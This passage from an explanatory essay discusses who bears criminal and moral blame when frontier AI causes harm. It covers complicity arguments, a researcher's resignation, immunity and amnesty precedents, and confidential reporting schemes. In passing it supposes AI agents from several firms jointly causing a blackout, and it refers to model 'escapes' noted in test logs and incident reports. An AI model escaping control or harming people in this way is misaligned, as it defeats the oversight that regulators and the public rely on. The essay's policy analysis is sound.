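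Sometimes several companies contribute to the same harm. In *TASRA* (2023), the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many firms interacted and briefly wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market. If agents from Northfield and Eastmoor caused a blackout together, each company might truthfully say that its own agents would have been harmless alone. Critch and Russell want regulators who can monitor how different companies' systems interact.

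A company might also try to blame the model, but California has limited that defence in civil cases. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* explains that a state law, AB 316, bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The company can still dispute whether it caused the harm or could have foreseen it.

### Staying, resigning and speaking out

Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. At both companies he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to a safety job, but decided that "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still has equity in OpenAI.

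One researcher's work may make very little difference to the danger, but that doesn't settle whether the researcher is to blame. The philosopher Jonathan Glover showed why in 1975 with the example of a hundred bandits who each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but together the thefts leave them all hungry. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what they knowingly help a group to do, even if the group would have managed without them. His example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which most of the airmen could have said that the city would have burned anyway.

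On Kutz's view, Coxon was right that an employee can be complicit. But nobody can be complicit in work that isn't wrong, and the dispute is about whether frontier development is wrong. How much blame an employee deserves also depends on what they knew, what they did and what they would have lost by refusing. A senior researcher who makes N6 more capable while privately expecting it to kill people deserves much more blame than someone who runs the payroll.

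Coxon stopped contributing when he resigned, but that did not undo his three years of work. If he had left quietly, Anthropic could have replaced him and little would have changed. Instead he posted his reasons, and the post had more than 115 million views within days, according to Axios. He also told the New York council that frontier development needs to slow down. But his evidence would be of limited use to a prosecutor. He says that current models pose no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He can describe what his colleagues fear from future models, but he hasn't accused them of a particular reckless act.

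Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and stayed at Anthropic to work on alignment. That is defensible if his research reduces the risk by more than his reputation adds to it by helping the company recruit and raise money. Outsiders can't easily measure this. People who stay can also see test logs and report escapes. An employee who stays and says nothing has the weakest defence. The argument that the work will happen anyway is less convincing when many employees act together, because Northfield could replace one researcher far more easily than fifty.

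### The cost of punishing candour

More than 2,400 people have signed Resistbot's *Tech CEO Threatening Our Lives*, a petition that wants AI executives jailed for reckless endangerment. It calls their estimates of the chance of extinction "public confessions". If prosecutors treated the estimates that way, other executives would learn not to share theirs.

How much information would be lost depends on what evidence prosecutors used. Estimates from interviews are mostly about AI as a whole, so they would help prosecutors little, and using them would deprive the public of a useful source of warnings. An incident report is much better evidence, but if staff feared prison, they might stop writing things down, and regulators would lose information they need to prevent the next escape. Supporters of prosecution reply that fear would also make companies more careful. Common Dreams predicts "very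 rapid and effective controls" if slowing down meant staying out of jail. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured which would be larger in AI.

Aviation offers one way to encourage companies to keep reporting their mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days. The program excludes crimes and accidents. A similar AI law could stop prosecutors from using a prompt and honest report against the company that filed it. Prosecutors could still use server logs and witnesses to prove that Northfield had ignored a leak.

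Legislators could also reward employees for reporting. One bill before the New York council would give whistleblowers a share of any resulting fines. A company that expected its staff to report an escape would have good reason to report it first.

A prosecutor can offer immunity to people who refuse to talk. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government may compel a witness to testify if it does not use the testimony, or anything derived from it, against that witness. An engineer who had run the hospital test on orders would be a good candidate for immunity, but the chief executive would not. In 1987 Congress gave immunity to Oliver North, a White House aide, to hear what he knew about secret arms sales to Iran. A jury later convicted him of three felonies, but an appeals court set the convictions aside because his televised testimony might have influenced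 the witnesses at his trial. A congressional committee could ruin the criminal case against Northfield's chief executive in the same way by granting immunity in exchange for testimony.

After apartheid, South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission could grant amnesty to people who had committed politically motivated crimes if they disclosed everything they had done. It began hearings in 1996. About 7,100 people applied, and the commission refused most of them. Amnesty protected people from both prosecution and lawsuits by victims. The family of Steve Biko, an activist who died after police interrogated him in 1977, challenged this in the Constitutional Court and lost. The commission later refused amnesty to the policemen involved, but in 2003 prosecutors said they would not charge them, and people who had kept silent could see that they were often safe from prosecution.

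The American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 produced a detailed history but deliberately blamed no individuals. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of "bad actors" would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson thinks this approach had serious drawbacks, because an inquiry that ignores individual responsibility is a poor guide for the people who must make the next decisions. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, by contrast, publicly identified people who had committed crimes, even when it spared them punishment.

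If a disaster involved several AI companies and only their staff could explain it, a commission could offer amnesty in exchange for confessions, as South Africa did after apartheid. But executives would confess only if they feared conviction, and training a frontier model is not a crime. The offer would work better on people who had lied to investigators or destroyed records, since they might already face prison. The amnesty would also have to bind the states, or an executive who confessed in Washington could still face charges in Florida.
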